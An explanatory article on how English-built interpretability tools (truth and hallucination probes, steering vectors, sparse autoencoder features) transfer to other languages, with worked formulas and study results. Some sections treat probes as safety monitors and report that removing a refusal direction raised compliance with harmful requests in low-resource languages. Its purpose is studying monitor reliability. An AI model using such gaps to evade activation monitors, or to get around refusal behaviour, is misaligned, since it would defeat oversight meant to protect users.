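# How probes, steering vectors and dictionary features found in English fail on other languages

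## Probes, steering vectors and dictionary features in a multilingual model

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Part of the appeal is safety, because a developer who can tell from the activations that a model represents a statement as false, or who can alter them so that the model declines a harmful request, has a check that doesn't depend on the model's own account of itself. Much of this work uses three tools. A linear probe reads a property from the activations, a steering vector changes them, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into parts that a person can name. Researchers build and test all three mostly on English text, though people use the same models in many languages. Published results on how well tools from English work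 in other languages, such as Swahili or Thai, range from losses of about one percent to near-total failure.

### The residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write what happens at layer j to the vector x of the token at position i as an addition:

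xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = xᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + Fⱼ(x₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, xᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Fⱼ is the layer's computation. It consists of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Each layer takes a running sum, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. It then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

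The smallest model in Meta's Llama-2 family has 32 layers, and its x has 4,096 entries; the largest has 80 layers, and its x has 8,192 entries. The length of x is the same at every layer of a given model, so a researcher can take x out at any layer, measure it, change it and put it back.

### A linear probe for truth

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents "Rome is the capital of France" as false. The raw material is a set of contrast pairs, texts that match except in one property: "Paris is the capital of France" against the sentence about Rome, "Two plus two is four" against "Two plus two is five", and some hundreds more. The researcher runs the model on every sentence, records x at one layer (at the full stop, say), and fits a linear classifier to the recorded vectors:

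score = w·x + b

Here w is a direction with as many entries as x, w·x is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. The probe outputs "true" if the score is above a threshold, usually zero. w and b are usually fitted by logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and looks for the values of w and b whose probabilities best match the known answers. A score of zero then corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model's own weights.

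Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, fitted probes of this kind at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They fitted a separate probe in each language for each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense. Probes for truth are fitted the same way.

A probe that does well on new sentences shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with truth in the training pairs. If the false sentences contain rarer word combinations, a probe that detects rarity will appear to detect truth, and there is no reason to expect the same correlation in Korean.

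### A steering vector for truth

The same recorded activations give a steering vector with no fitting at all. It is the difference between two averages:

v = (mean x over true statements) − (mean x over false statements)

To use a steering vector v, the researcher adds it to the residual stream while the model runs, x ← x + γv, where γ sets the strength. If v captures truth, adding it while the model processes "Rome is the capital of France. Is this correct?" should make "Yes" more likely, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, illustrate steering vectors with the activation for "love" minus the activation for "hate". They had to check the steered output for incoherence and stuttering, because steering can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

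The subtraction isolates whatever differs between the two sets of texts, including differences the researcher didn't intend. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, use this to push the model's processing towards English, with a vector they get by averaging the differences between English questions and the same questions in another language.

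The probe direction w and the steering vector v can differ, even for the same property at the same layer. Logistic regression gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for irrelevant reasons, while a difference of means does not. If the activations for true and false statements follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best probe direction is w = Σ⁻¹v. An English probe and an English steering vector can therefore perform differently in a new language.

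### A dictionary feature for truth

Both tools so far start from a property that the researcher chose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the notation of Brinkmann and colleagues, with the letters changed to avoid a clash:

x = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + ε(x)

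Each dᵢ is a dictionary direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the strength at which it fires for x. Together they make up one dictionary feature. For any x, nearly all the fᵢ(x) are zero. The term c is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Training keeps ε(x) small while penalising the use of many directions at once.

The SAE is trained without labelled true and false statements, so the researcher has to look for a truth feature afterwards, either by comparing how each feature fires on the two halves of the contrast pairs or by searching the feature labels. A label is a short description, usually written by another language model that has seen the texts on which the feature fires most. The researcher might find one feature labelled "correct statements of fact", several narrower ones for geography and arithmetic, or nothing. If they find one,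 fᵢ(x) can serve as a probe score and dᵢ as a steering direction. The label summarises the strongest examples in some body of text, so if that text is English, it gives no information about what makes the feature fire in Thai.

### Why the tools come from English

Estimates of English's share of the web differ by more than a factor of two. W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by web servers* (2026) put it at 49.5% of websites with a known language on 10 September 2026, and its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows it between 49.2% and 49.7% throughout the preceding year. *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, puts English at 20.08% of web pages, just ahead of Chinese at 19.04%. W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, partly by estimation, which probably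 explains some of the gap.

For a language model, the amount of training text in each language matters. Developers take much of this text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that 42.1% of the archive's pages are in English, while 18.5% of the world's population speaks it. Training mixes can be far more skewed towards English. The Llama-2 corpus was 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese, though in a corpus of two trillion tokens even 0.13% is 2.6 billion tokens.

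Most of the data available for building these tools is also in English. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing datasets, *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* finds that English-only datasets account for 57.4% of the volume and 79.4% of all downloads to date. A researcher looking for ready-made contrast pairs will mostly find English ones. The text used to train SAEs is skewed toward English too. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million tokens of The Pile, a largely English collection, and then checked on a multilingual corpus that reconstruction still worked for other languages. Research habits also contribute. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier studies of what different parts of a model do and complained that these dealt only with English.

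### Early, middle and late layers

A probe, steering vector or dictionary feature found in English might work in other languages if the model's middle layers use a space that languages at least partly share. Under this hypothesis, the early layers process the specific input language, and the late layers convert the middle layers' result into the output language. A truth probe fitted in the middle layers would then detect something common to all the languages.

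The account took its present form in 2024, when Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 prompts with four French words and their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. They then used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding at every intermediate layer, to see which word the residual stream would produce if the model stopped there. In the first half of the layers, the Chinese and English words for "flower" both had negligible probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only later, spiking over the last five layers. The pattern held for all three model sizes and in a fill-the-gap task.

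Zhao and colleagues saw the same movement from the input language to English and back, and tested it by switching off neurons that were consistently important for text in one language. Switching off about 0.13% of neurons reduced the average summarisation score of Vicuna, an open chat model, from 26.6 to 0.37 across four languages, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, found such neurons mainly in the top and bottom layers, which is consistent with this movement.

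Zhao and colleagues held that the model converts the question into English and reasons in English in its middle layers. Wendler and colleagues held that these layers represent concepts, which happen to lie nearer to English words than to words in other languages. The logit lens cannot easily settle this disagreement, because it only shows which vocabulary token a vector most resembles.

Moving activations between languages gives better evidence. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) averaged a model's activations for one concept over translation prompts in several language pairs, then inserted the average into a prompt to translate a different word between two other languages. In the paper's illustration, activations for "mill" from Spanish–English and Polish–Russian prompts go into an Estonian–French prompt about a skirt, and the output becomes "moulin", French for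 mill. The concept changes but the output language stays the same, which could not happen if the activation were tied to its source languages. Across 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages, the transplant worked about as well as ordinary translation or better for most language pairs, starting early in training. How well a language aligned with the shared concept space varied with its share of the training data.

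Brinkmann and colleagues found that languages shared up to half of the most influential features for a given grammatical property. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. They trained their dictionary on mostly English activations, which may have favoured features that English also uses.

More recent work keeps the three-stage outline but is less definite about most of the details. *LinguaMap* (2026) compared activations for the same exam questions in English and in each of five other languages. It found that similarity rises in the early layers, stays steady through the middle and drops at the end. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes the three stages as the prevailing view. But *Shared Doubt* (2026) reports no consensus on whether the middle layers map everything to one language or to a language-neutral region.

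How much a model relies on English seems to follow its training mix. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese was dominant in a Llama model given extra Chinese training. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) cites work in which models trained on a balanced mix of languages relied on those languages. When Schut and colleagues had models write Mandarin, 71% of the words passed through an English equivalent in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English, compared with 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

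The pattern also depends on model size. Lim and colleagues compared the probability of answers in the prompt's own language with that of their English translations, layer by layer, in six Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. In the smaller models, the English translations were more probable in the middle layers. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, answers in the prompt's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards. If that trend continues, the three-stage account describes the largest models, which are of most concern for safety, less well than the small models researchers usually test it on. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters.

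*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that a multilingual model's middle layers are language-neutral. Martins and Dunn trained a classifier to identify a sentence's language, out of about 200, from the activations at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Its F-score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. At layer 8, 98 to 99% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences with identical content were still closest to the average for their own language. The study covers one small model, and Martins and Dunn do not claim that it lacks shared concepts, but the results show that its middle layers still encode the input language.

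### Shared representations and tools that transfer

One vector can hold both a concept shared across languages and a persistent language signal. Schut and colleagues propose, roughly, that the activation for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, and that the activation for the Dutch phrase is the same Ottawa part plus a part for Dutch. Blending the activations for one fact in two languages largely preserved the models' accuracy, as this decomposition predicts.

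Now take the English truth probe to Dutch, and assume the best case for sharing, in which every Dutch activation equals its English counterpart plus one fixed language offset d. The score becomes

w·(x + d) + b = (w·x + b) + w·d

so every Dutch statement's score moves by the same amount, w·d. Say that true statements score about +2 in English and false ones about −2, and that w·d is −5. In Dutch the true ones score −3 and the false ones −7. With its threshold at zero, the probe calls every Dutch statement false, although the model represents truth in Dutch exactly as it does in English and the probe still ranks every true statement above every false one.

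Steering vectors can also go wrong when languages share representations. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept from different languages were similar but kept a component specific to the language of origin, so adding a vector also adds that component. Two languages may also share a dictionary feature's direction, while the offset keeps the activation below the level at which the feature fires.

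The inference also fails in the other direction. If a probe has learned to detect implausible numbers instead of falsehood, it will transfer well to any language that uses the same digits, but its high score there is not evidence of a shared representation of truth.

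## What counts as a failure of transfer

If an English truth probe classifies 90% of English statements correctly but only 70% of Thai ones, the 20-point drop has several possible causes. The model may not represent truth in Thai, or may represent it along a different direction than in English. Or the direction may be right but the scores shifted, as in the Dutch example above, so that the English threshold is wrong for Thai. With steering, the vector may also work, but the behaviour it should change may be missing in the target language or already at its limit. These causes need different fixes, and some are not faults of the tool.

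### The transfer gap

An English-derived tool fails to transfer to the extent that it does worse in the target language than a tool of the same kind built in that language. For probes, the reference is a native probe, which a researcher trains and tests in the target language:

transfer gap = native probe's score − English-trained probe's score, both in the target language

Suppose a truth probe trained on English scores 90% on English statements and 70% on Thai ones, while a probe trained on Thai scores 85% on the same Thai statements (the numbers are invented). The transfer gap is the 15-point difference between the two probes on Thai. Thai activations hold information about truth that the English probe misses, and a better direction or threshold could recover it. The other 5 points of the English probe's 20-point drop would remain even with a probe trained on Thai.

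Now suppose the native probe reaches only 55%, giving a transfer gap of −15 points. On 200 test statements, half of them true, the accuracy of a probe that guesses has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 55% is hard to tell from chance, while 70% is far above it. The odd result is the low score of the native probe, which serves as the reference. The native probe may have had too few training examples, or the English probe may pick up a cue in the test statements unrelated to truth, but neither would be a failure of transfer.

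Papers differ in which scores they subtract. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026), on detecting when a speaker has finished, subtracts the average cross-language score from the average same-language score. This gives one figure for all the languages, which can hide a collapse in transfer for one of them. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, moved truth probes between styles of English medical writing and compared each probe's score on the new style with its score on the old one. In the Thai example, that method gives a loss of 20 points regardless of the native probe's score.

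Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a more general reason for wanting a reference. Garg reads each probe score against a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on noisier data. A probe's score (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop doesn't show that the representation was damaged, because the noisier data were less informative. The highest achievable score, which Garg could calculate exactly, fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of it recovered stayed about the same (0.78 before, 0.82 after).

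Nobody can calculate the highest accuracy a probe could reach on truth in Thai, so a native probe's accuracy has to serve as an estimate of that ceiling. With chance (50%) as the floor, the English probe in the example recovers (70 − 50)/(85 − 50), or 57%, of what the better native probe finds. Against the weaker native probe, the same calculation gives (70 − 50)/(55 − 50), or 400%, a sign that the weaker probe's accuracy is too low to use as the ceiling.

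### A fair native probe

When the training sets for two languages differ in size, the transfer gap partly reflects that difference. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 labelled statements in English and 100 in Thai. An activation has thousands of entries, so a linear classifier can separate the 100 Thai examples perfectly using patterns that match the labels only by chance, and then do badly on new ones. The native score, from the classifier trained on Thai, will understate what the Thai activations contain, and the transfer gap will be too small. Reversing the imbalance would make the gap too large.

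The obvious remedy is to give every language the same number of examples. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) capped each language at 300 sentence pairs, and native probes were still no better than chance in four of seventeen languages. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) gave the English probe and each native probe 2,100 prompts. It also kept all translations of a problem together, in either the training or the test data, so no probe had seen a test problem in another language.

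Training sets with the same number of prompts can still differ in how many the model answers correctly. The probes of Paganelli and colleagues predict, before a model starts writing, whether it will solve a maths problem. One of their models, Qwen3-4B, succeeded on 71.6% of attempts in English and 14.5% in Swahili. If those rates hold in the training data, the English probe learned from the equivalent of about 1,500 successes and the native Swahili probe from about 300.

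The transferred probe and the native probe also need to be tested on the same texts. A probe that Mishra and colleagues trained on one medical exam scored an AUROC of only 0.561 on a second exam, while a probe trained on the second exam scored 0.766. Most of this gap came from a difference in wording rather than from the signal lying in a different direction. The 0.766 comes from questions and answers that a language model had rewritten in textbook style, and the transferred probe scores 0.727 on rewritten items from the same exam. The native probe's score also rests on just 40 test statements.

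### Telling the causes apart

AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change AUROC. In the Dutch example, the probe classified every statement as false, so its accuracy on a balanced test would be 50%, but its AUROC would be 1. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy at the English threshold therefore makes displaced scores visible, and the native probe helps distinguish between the other two causes. The invented results below show how three languages with equally poor accuracy can differ.

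| English probe's accuracy at the English threshold | English probe's AUROC | Native probe's accuracy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.53 | 54% | The probes find no usable representation |
| 52% | 0.55 | 86% | Truth lies along a different direction |
| 52% | 0.93 | 86% | The direction works, but the scores are displaced |

The clearest real case of a misplaced threshold comes from a model's own answers. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B whether two names belonged to the same person. With the question and both names in Malayalam, the model accepted only 5.3% of matching pairs and rejected every non-matching pair. Yet the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores ranked matching pairs above non-matching ones with an AUROC of 0.925.

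In Marathi, Gopal and colleagues added one constant to this margin, chosen on separate validation pairs. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs) rose from 0.525 to 0.879. A probe trained on other pairs of names in Latin script, using the activations at the second name, reached 0.933, so the threshold accounted for most of the shortfall. However, a simple classifier that used only the similarity of the two spellings also scored 0.933. When they chose non-matching names with more similar spellings, the spelling classifier fell to 0.796, while a second probe, which used the activations at the question mark, fell only from 0.925 to 0.908. This smaller drop is better evidence that the activations hold more than spelling.

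Paganelli and colleagues found a milder version across languages. For Qwen3-4B, the English probe's AUROC averaged 0.729 over nine other languages, compared with 0.758 for native probes. But the English probe's predicted chances of success were off by an average of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the native probes. Over all eight model configurations, the errors averaged 9.5 points for the English probes and 3.2 for the native probes.

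Displaced activations may not explain all of that error, because success rates differ so much between English and Swahili. Even if the probe gave each Swahili problem the same score as its English original, its predictions would usually be too optimistic. The different success rates also distort plain accuracy. A probe that always predicted failure would be right 85.5% of the time in Swahili, so measuring accuracy at a fixed threshold requires balanced test data or a balanced score.

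Real results usually fit more than one row of the table. With gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting, the English probe's AUROC averaged 0.603, compared with 0.690 for the native probes. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so at least part of the English direction seems to be wrong for the other languages. The English probe also made larger errors in predicted probability.

The hardest conclusion to support is that the model doesn't represent the property at all. A native probe that scores at chance shows only that a linear classifier couldn't find the property at that layer and token with that much data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that the refusal directions for English and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, were almost perpendicular at layer 30 of Qwen2.5-14B. They were most alike around layers 35 to 40, so a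 test at layer 30 alone would have missed the later similarity.

If you search many layers, some layer will do well by luck. When Mishra and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the best layer for a given test scored as high as 0.622. A native probe with an AUROC of 0.6 at its best layer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents what the probe was trained to detect.

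### Random vectors as a control for steering

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes. To show that an English steering vector for some property transfers to Thai, a researcher therefore has to compare it with a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. If the two have the same effect, nothing specific to the property has transferred. Rahbar measures the random vector's effect separately in each target language, which matters because adding any vector may change outputs more in some languages than in others.

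The random vector also needs the same tuning as the real one. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors from the test language scored 65.87 on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in many languages, while random vectors of equal length scored 62.43. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the real vectors beat random ones by 0.19 to 1.29 points. The paper's explanation is that searching over layers, strengths and positions on validation data partly adapts even a random direction to the task. A researcher who tuned only the real vector would wrongly credit it with some of the gain from tuning.

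A vector's length also matters when it is compared with a native vector. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) reports that English sentiment vectors can be large enough to make a model's output in low-resource languages break down. An English vector that fails because it is too long may still point in a good direction.

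In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran most of these controls side by side. They had four models continue plain image captions in six languages and counted how often the text contained an idiom, metaphor, irony or sarcasm. In Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced the intended figure of speech in 1.1% of outputs without steering, 0.2% with a random vector, 2.9% with a Bengali vector and 0.6% with vectors from other languages.

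The last figure reflects a floor effect rather than a failure of transfer. In a floor effect, a behaviour is so rare that even a good vector produces little of it, and here the native vector hardly worked either. The Bengali direction exists, since Bengali vectors raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but Bengali text responds little to steering. The model can produce more figurative language in Bengali, since its rate reached 20.8% when the prompt asked for it outright.

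Ministral-3-8B, another model in the study, had an actual transfer gap in Bengali. Its Bengali rate was 8.3% without steering and 9.6% with a random vector. The native vector raised the rate to 20.6%. Vectors from other languages raised it to 13.3%, less than half the native vector's increase.

### Effect as a share of the possible change

A ceiling effect is the opposite problem, in which the behaviour is already so common that steering has little left to add. Comparing raw changes between languages is then misleading. If p₀ is the rate of a behaviour before steering and p₁ the rate after, the share of the possible change is

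(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) for a vector meant to raise the rate

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀ for a vector meant to lower it

Ivanova uses the upper formula for refusal experiments. Removing the English refusal direction from the activations should make a model comply with more harmful requests, and adding it should make the model comply with fewer. The table applies the matching formula to Ivanova's compliance rates for Qwen2.5-14B.

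| Language | Compliance before | After removing the direction | Share of possible rise | After adding the direction | Share of possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | over 99% | 1% | 96% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 81% | 41% | 53% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 89% | 43% | 53% |

Removing the English direction raised compliance by 75 points in Belarusian and by less than 10 in Bashkir and Tajik. The raw change understates the effect in Bashkir and Tajik, where compliance was already high and removing the direction closed most of the remaining gap to full compliance. When the direction is added, the raw change instead overstates how well it works in Bashkir. Compliance fell by 47 points there, about twice the fall in Belarusian, but the model still complied with 41% of harmful requests in Bashkir and almost none in Belarusian. For anyone relying on the vector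 as a safeguard, the remaining 41% matters more than the size of the fall.

The share becomes unstable when the starting rate is close to 100%. In Bashkir the gap is only 12.1 points, so each point of measurement error moves the share by about 0.08. When Ivanova removed Bashkir's own refusal direction, compliance fell from 87.9% to 72.2%, which gives a share of −1.30. The same 15.7-point fall from a starting rate of 50% would give −0.31. A share is only safe to interpret alongside the two raw rates.

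## How well English-trained probes read other languages

Some English-trained probes score almost as well in another language as in English, but at least one English-trained detector has done worse than guessing in another language. In an early test, *Truth is Universal* (2024) applied truth probes fitted to English statements to German ones. Researchers have since tested probes for high-stakes conversations, hallucination and grammaticality in about a dozen languages. They have also tested English probes for unsafe requests, as in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), and for whether a model knows the answer to a question. Several of these studies don't compare the English probe with one trained in the target language.

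### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (Arrrlex, williambankes and colleagues, 2025) describes linear classifiers trained to flag conversations with potentially serious consequences. In a five-week student project for an AI safety course sprint in January 2026, Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian and ran such probes on them without retraining. Mean AUROC fell by about one percent, from 0.9046 in English to 0.8957 in Indonesian on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.8972 to 0.8873 on Gemma 3 12B.

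Wiryadi compared the probes' scores on Indonesian with their scores on English and did not report a probe trained on Indonesian, so these drops are not transfer gaps. If Indonesian conversations are about as easy to classify as English ones, the transfer gap is also about 0.01. The probes' scores fell more within English, by 6 to 13%, when they moved from the synthetic conversations they were trained on to more natural ones. Wiryadi considers this the more pressing problem for deployment.

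Wiryadi also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that fire more often when the probe is wrong. On Llama, some features were 10 to 15% more common in errors than in correct predictions, and they loosely matched the topics of technical infrastructure and finance. On Gemma, the search found nothing useful. The Llama result weakly suggests that the subject of a conversation is a source of error, but the match is too loose to rule out the Indonesian language itself as the cause.

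A monitor in use also needs a threshold. An operator might set it so that the probe flags 5% of ordinary English conversations. If the scores of ordinary and high-stakes conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 then catches about 57% of the high-stakes ones. If Indonesian scores were all one standard deviation lower than English ones, the AUROC would still be 0.90, but the probe would catch only about 20%. If they were all one standard deviation higher, it would catch 88% but also flag 26% of ordinary conversations. Wiryadi's AUROC figures are compatible with all three outcomes.

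### Hallucinated answers

A hallucination is a confident answer that is wrong or has no support. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tests whether a hallucination detector works across languages. Six models answered the same 772 questions in English and Arabic, taken from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o judged which answers were hallucinations. Each model wrote its own answers, so it could get a question right in one language and wrong in the other.

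For each model, Alansari and colleagues trained one detector on English answers and another on Arabic answers. The Arabic-trained detector is the native reference. The table gives the AUROC of both on Arabic answers.

| Model | Arabic-trained detector | English-trained detector | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
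| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Silma-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

With 193 test questions, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the gaps for Phi-4-mini, Aya and Qwen2.5 are hard to distinguish from zero. Silma's gap is far too large to be sampling noise. Its English-trained detector rated a correct Arabic answer as more suspicious than a hallucinated one slightly more than half the time.

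Alansari and colleagues' detectors are small three-layer neural networks, not linear probes, and they classify a list of summary numbers for each answer rather than the activations themselves. Some of the numbers measure how much the activations and attention patterns change from one sampled layer to the next, and others describe how confident the model was in each token. Good transfer therefore means that hallucinations produce similar patterns in these numbers in both languages, which could happen without a shared truth direction. Likewise, Silma's result doesn't show that a linear probe would fail.

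Arabic token probabilities were lower and more spread out than English ones, so Alansari and colleagues rescaled every feature separately in each language to follow the same bell curve. This removes any uniform shift in a feature between languages, which is one likely cause of failure. But the rescaling uses the Arabic test answers (without their labels), so this isn't quite zero-shot transfer. The native detectors also used a simpler rescaling, and that difference could explain part of each gap.

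Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on large, balanced multilingual text align their languages better than models adapted for Arabic. ALLaM and Silma fit this explanation, but Ministral, a multilingual model, lost more than ALLaM. Aya's English-trained detector lost only 0.03 in Arabic, while its Arabic-trained detector lost 0.26 in English, scoring 0.57 against the English-trained detector's 0.83. Alignment can't fully explain this difference, because the distance between English and Arabic inside Aya is the same in both directions. English answers may have given the detector cleaner examples to learn from, as Alansari and colleagues propose for a related result.

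The language effect looks smaller on a second Arabic dataset, HalluScore. English-trained detectors averaged 0.65 on it across the six models. Detectors trained on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA, which were also tested on a new dataset but in the same language, averaged 0.70. The difference of 0.05 is less than half the average gap of 0.12 in the table. It is also less certain, because some models hallucinated on nearly all of HalluScore, which left few correct answers to rank.

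In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) cover more languages but give less information about transfer. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate two English question-answering datasets, HaluEval and TriviaQA, into French, Bangla and Amharic, then ran the translated questions and answers through Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. On HaluEval, AUROC with Mistral was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. AUROC with Llama-2 was nearly the same in English and French and slightly lower in Bangla and Amharic. On TriviaQA, the Amharic scores were 0.758 with Mistral and 0.734 with Llama-2.

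Their detector isn't a linear probe either. It passes statistics from many layers through its own transformer and then through six classifiers, and combines the results. Alvi and colleagues call the result cross-lingual transfer, but they also describe pooling the English data with the translations, so it's unclear whether they trained the detector on English alone. If they did, the Amharic score reflects both imperfect transfer and a lower limit on what even a detector trained on Amharic could score. If they trained it on all four languages, the scores are closer to those of detectors trained on each language, and the drop of about 0.20 in Amharic has little to do with transfer. Alvi and colleagues attribute the drop to the base models, which are poor at recalling facts in Amharic.

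The TriviaQA scores need extra caution because the correct answers are the dataset's reference answers, while a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the wrong ones. A detector could do well by recognising which answers a language model wrote, and this could still work after translation.

### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Among linear probes, those for grammaticality have the widest published tests. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 English sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They fitted a logistic regression to the activation at the last token, usually a full stop, to separate the originals from the damaged copies. They chose the layer using only English data.

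Wang and colleagues tested these probes on acceptability benchmarks in six other languages, where the errors are mostly subtler than scrambled words. The AUROC scores were:

| Model | Swedish | Dutch | Italian | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
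| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Most of these scores are modest, but the probes didn't do very well in English either. The Gemma-2-9B probe scored 0.79 on BLiMP, a large English benchmark of sentence pairs, and about 0.69 on SyntaxGym, another English set, both lower than its Swedish score. The benchmarks clearly differ in difficulty, and without native probes we can't tell how much of the 0.18 gap between Swedish and Russian comes from the language.

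Wang and colleagues' baseline was the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. By AUROC, the English-trained probe matched or beat this baseline in every language and model in the table. For Gemma-2-9B in Russian, the probe scored 0.65 and the baseline 0.47. So the probe detects something in these languages that the output probabilities don't show directly. But on matched Dutch pairs, with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical, comparing probabilities identified the grammatical sentence more often than the probe did in all four models.

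Probes trained in other languages transferred less well than English ones. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on each of the six non-English benchmarks and tested it on the other five. The 30 scores average 0.53, barely above chance, compared with 0.60 for the English-trained probe of the same model. None of these probes beat the English one in any test language, though the Swedish-trained probe tied with it in Italian at 0.59. Wang and colleagues suggest that English, which dominates the training text, also dominates the model's internal space.

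That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The English probe learned from a large, balanced set of grammatical and crudely damaged sentences, whereas the others learned from benchmarks of varying size with different kinds of error. In the Italian benchmark, 84% of the sentences are grammatical. The comparison also covers only Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest of the four models. A fairer test would be to damage 50,000 Russian sentences in the same way and train a probe on them.

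Li and Kim (2026) do provide native probes in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. Their probe is the difference between the mean activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, calculated in the same way as a steering vector. They tested it on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin benchmarks in five models. They trained the native probes on other benchmark sets in the same language, so these probes also had to generalise to new kinds of error. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points.

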